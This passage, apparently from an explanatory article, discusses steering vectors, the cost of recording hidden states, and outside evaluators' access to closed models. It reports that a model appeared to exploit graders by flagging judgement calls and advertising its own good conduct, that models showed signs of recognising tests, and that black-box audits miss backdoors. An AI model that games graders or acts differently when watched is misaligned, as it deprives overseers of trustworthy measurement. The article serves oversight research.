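Desai and colleagues' description is also ambiguous. They write that they add the vector after the LayerNorm, but also that they add it to the attention output. A vector added to the attention output has a direct path, but one added to the normalised copy that a component reads does not, because the model never adds that copy to the stream.

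The released model may also differ from the served model. Schmitt-Ulms warns that small mismatches between the hidden states in vLLM and Hugging Face's library can cause bugs, even with the same weights. A provider may also store the weights at lower precision to save memory, or put its own instructions before the user's prompt. Jalal-Kamali compared six models, two with open weights, through their public services. He studied the internals of only Llama-3.3-70B because no other model's released weights matched the version he had tested. Where log-probabilities are available, a simple check is to compare them for the same prompts on both versions.

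### Storage and speed

A steering vector with 4,096 16-bit entries takes up only about 8 KB. *On representation steering* compares such a vector with the keys and values that a 7-billion-parameter model stores for 4,096 tokens, which by its figures take up about 4,000 times as much space. That ratio is too low for a model such as Llama 2 7B, which stores 8,192 numbers per layer and token, because the paper's example assumes only 128.

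Recording states takes far more storage than adding a vector to them. Saving one state of 4,096 numbers from each of 32 layers, at two bytes per number, takes about 0.26 MB for every token.

| What to store, at 16 bits per number | Size |
|---|---|
| One vector of 4,096 numbers | 8 KB |
| States of that width from 32 layers, one token | 0.26 MB |
| States of that width from 4 layers, 8,192 tokens | 268 MB |
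| States of 8,192 numbers from 80 layers, 1,500 tokens | 1.97 GB |

The third row is Schmitt-Ulms's example and shows why vLLM writes states to a file instead of including them in its reply. The last row is from Desai and colleagues and matches Llama 3.1 70B. Recording the attention and MLP outputs as well would triple the amount of data.

At this rate, large datasets soon become impractical. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, by the interpretability research company Goodfire, uses the example of 3 billion tokens, about half of English Wikipedia. Recording their states at 100 tokens per second would take about a year. The states from a single layer of width 4,096 would fill 25 terabytes, and those from 32 layers would fill nearly 800. Goodfire modified an inference engine to reach tens of thousands of tokens per second. But building a mean-difference vector requires only a running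 total, so the storage stays at a few kilobytes regardless of the number of prompts.

Adding a vector also takes very little arithmetic, only 4,096 additions per token and layer, while an 8-billion-parameter model performs about 16 billion operations per token. The extra software around the addition is what slows the engine down. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for a vLLM-based steering program with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using vectors of zeros so that the text would stay the same. For batches of short answers, adding a vector at one layer reduced the speed by 10.3%, and adding vectors at all 28 layers reduced it by 12.3%. For long answers, the reductions were 4.2% and 6.5%. Since 28 additions slowed the program only a little more than one did, most of the slowdown must be a fixed overhead. The percentage slowdown would probably be smaller in a larger model.

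The choice of software affects speed much more than the choice of vector. In a test that recorded one layer's states for 1,000 answers from a 30-billion-parameter model, *vLLM-Lens* was 8 times as fast as Hugging Face's library and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM running without recording. Its developers acknowledge that the results may favour it because they ran the tests on computers they had optimised it for, and an unreleased version of NNsight was about as fast as vLLM-Lens on a single chip. They mainly wanted to study very large models, because other researchers had found signs that open models with 750 billion and a trillion parameters were aware of being tested, but had not found them in smaller models.

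### How Anthropic uses added vectors in its own models

Developers have write access to their closed models, and Anthropic has documented how it uses that access in safety testing. Hua recounts in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that in 2025 Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release along autoencoder features related to being tested.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a more detailed experiment. During training, the model sometimes seemed to take into account that another model would grade its work. To find out whether this affected its behaviour, the researchers computed the difference between the hidden states at the end of "The Assistant is writing code:" and those from similar sentences that mentioned grading. They added the resulting vectors at every layer, weakly enough that the quality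 of the output hardly suffered.

The steered model showed less of three habits that graders seemed to reward: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, drawing attention to its own good conduct, and declaring that it had followed the instructions. Its score from the graders also fell, most with the vector most specific to exploiting a grader. For comparison, the researchers also built a vector from two sentences about a train arriving at and leaving a station.

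The result is limited because Anthropic used a model that differed from the released one in ways that could matter. It also remains possible that awareness of graders makes a model exploit loopholes in general, which would be more worrying. The card suggests testing this directly by steering toward grader awareness and checking whether the model exploits loopholes more, but gives no results. Nobody outside Anthropic can run that test on this model without write access.

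Anthropic also considered using steering vectors on its customers' requests. The first version of the card, published on 9 June 2026, announced a safeguard against people who use Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models. According to the original passage, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic would have made the answers less useful without telling the user, through methods such as changing the prompt or adding steering vectors.

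The plan caused an outcry. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that researchers could no longer trust their own measurements of the model. Anthropic dropped the secrecy the next evening. When the safeguard detects such a request, the user now sees a notice that either an older model answered or the request was blocked. The original passage does not establish that steering vectors were ever in use.

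A customer with only text access would have had little chance of noticing the vector. A weak vector changes the probabilities of words, and telling such a change from chance takes many samples. A customer with log-probabilities could detect the change by repeating a fixed prompt and comparing the numbers, but could not tell from them whether a vector, a hidden instruction or new weights had caused it. Investigators of an incident have the same problem. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* notes that anyone who sees only inputs and outputs depends on the model's owner for everything deeper. To reproduce a steered answer, investigators would need the vector, its strength, and the layers and positions where the provider added it.

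### The dispute over access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators of closed models mostly work with text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes their access as often limited to an ordinary API and dependent on what the developer allows, and deeper access as "highly limited". Some evaluators get versions of a model that the public does not. Anthropic's card mentions testers who received a version without harmlessness training. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the research organisation METR tested an early version of the later Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Such versions make it easier to find out what the model can do, but they do not let evaluators test what a hidden state contributes to an answer.

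Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* cites them for the finding that black-box methods do not reliably detect backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) or jailbreaks. It adds that evaluators can sample only a tiny part of all possible inputs, so the result depends on how skilfully they write prompts.

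Behavioural tests have a further weakness if the model can tell that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's examples, Mythos 5 refused a harmful request while its internal states suggested that it suspected a test. Anthropic could not determine whether the suspicion had contributed to the refusal. To find out, an evaluator has to weaken the suspicion and see whether the model still refuses. This requires write access to the hidden states, because reading more of them would not answer the question. This is probably the best argument for giving evaluators more than read access.

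An evaluator who adds vectors would need the same controls as any other researcher, and harmful behaviour under steering would not show that an ordinary user could cause it.

Developers have reasons to refuse access. Added vectors can weaken a model's safety training, so write access needs at least as much protection as a version of the model without safeguards. Every additional organisation that holds a copy would also give thieves another target. Anthropic concedes in its card for Mythos 5 that a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at the model's unprotected abilities in biology, for example by stealing the weights.

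Read access reveals commercial secrets, though not the weights. One recorded hidden state reveals the width d, and a full set reveals the number of layers. Complete logits alone reveal the width, because every logit vector is W_U times a vector of d numbers. The logit vectors of GPT-2 small therefore span at most 768 of 50,257 dimensions, however many prompts someone tries. Hidden states could also help a competitor train a model to imitate the original. Anthropic already tries to prevent competitors from doing this with text.

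These objections apply more to handing over weights or hidden states than to running an evaluator's experiment. In an arrangement like NDIF's, the evaluator would send contrasting prompts, a layer and a range of strengths. The developer's computers would calculate the vector, add it and return only the text or a few scores, so the hidden states would stay with the developer. Someone would still have to review the requests for misuse. The evaluator would also have to trust that the developer had run the experiment as specified and on the model it sells. In its own grader experiment, Anthropic used a version it did not sell.

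So far, the law has done more to support outside evaluation in general than access to hidden states. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to independent outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Six months later, *Frontier AI Auditing* still described access as the developer's decision, and predicted that access to internals would become more important as evaluators reach the limits of what they can learn from text.
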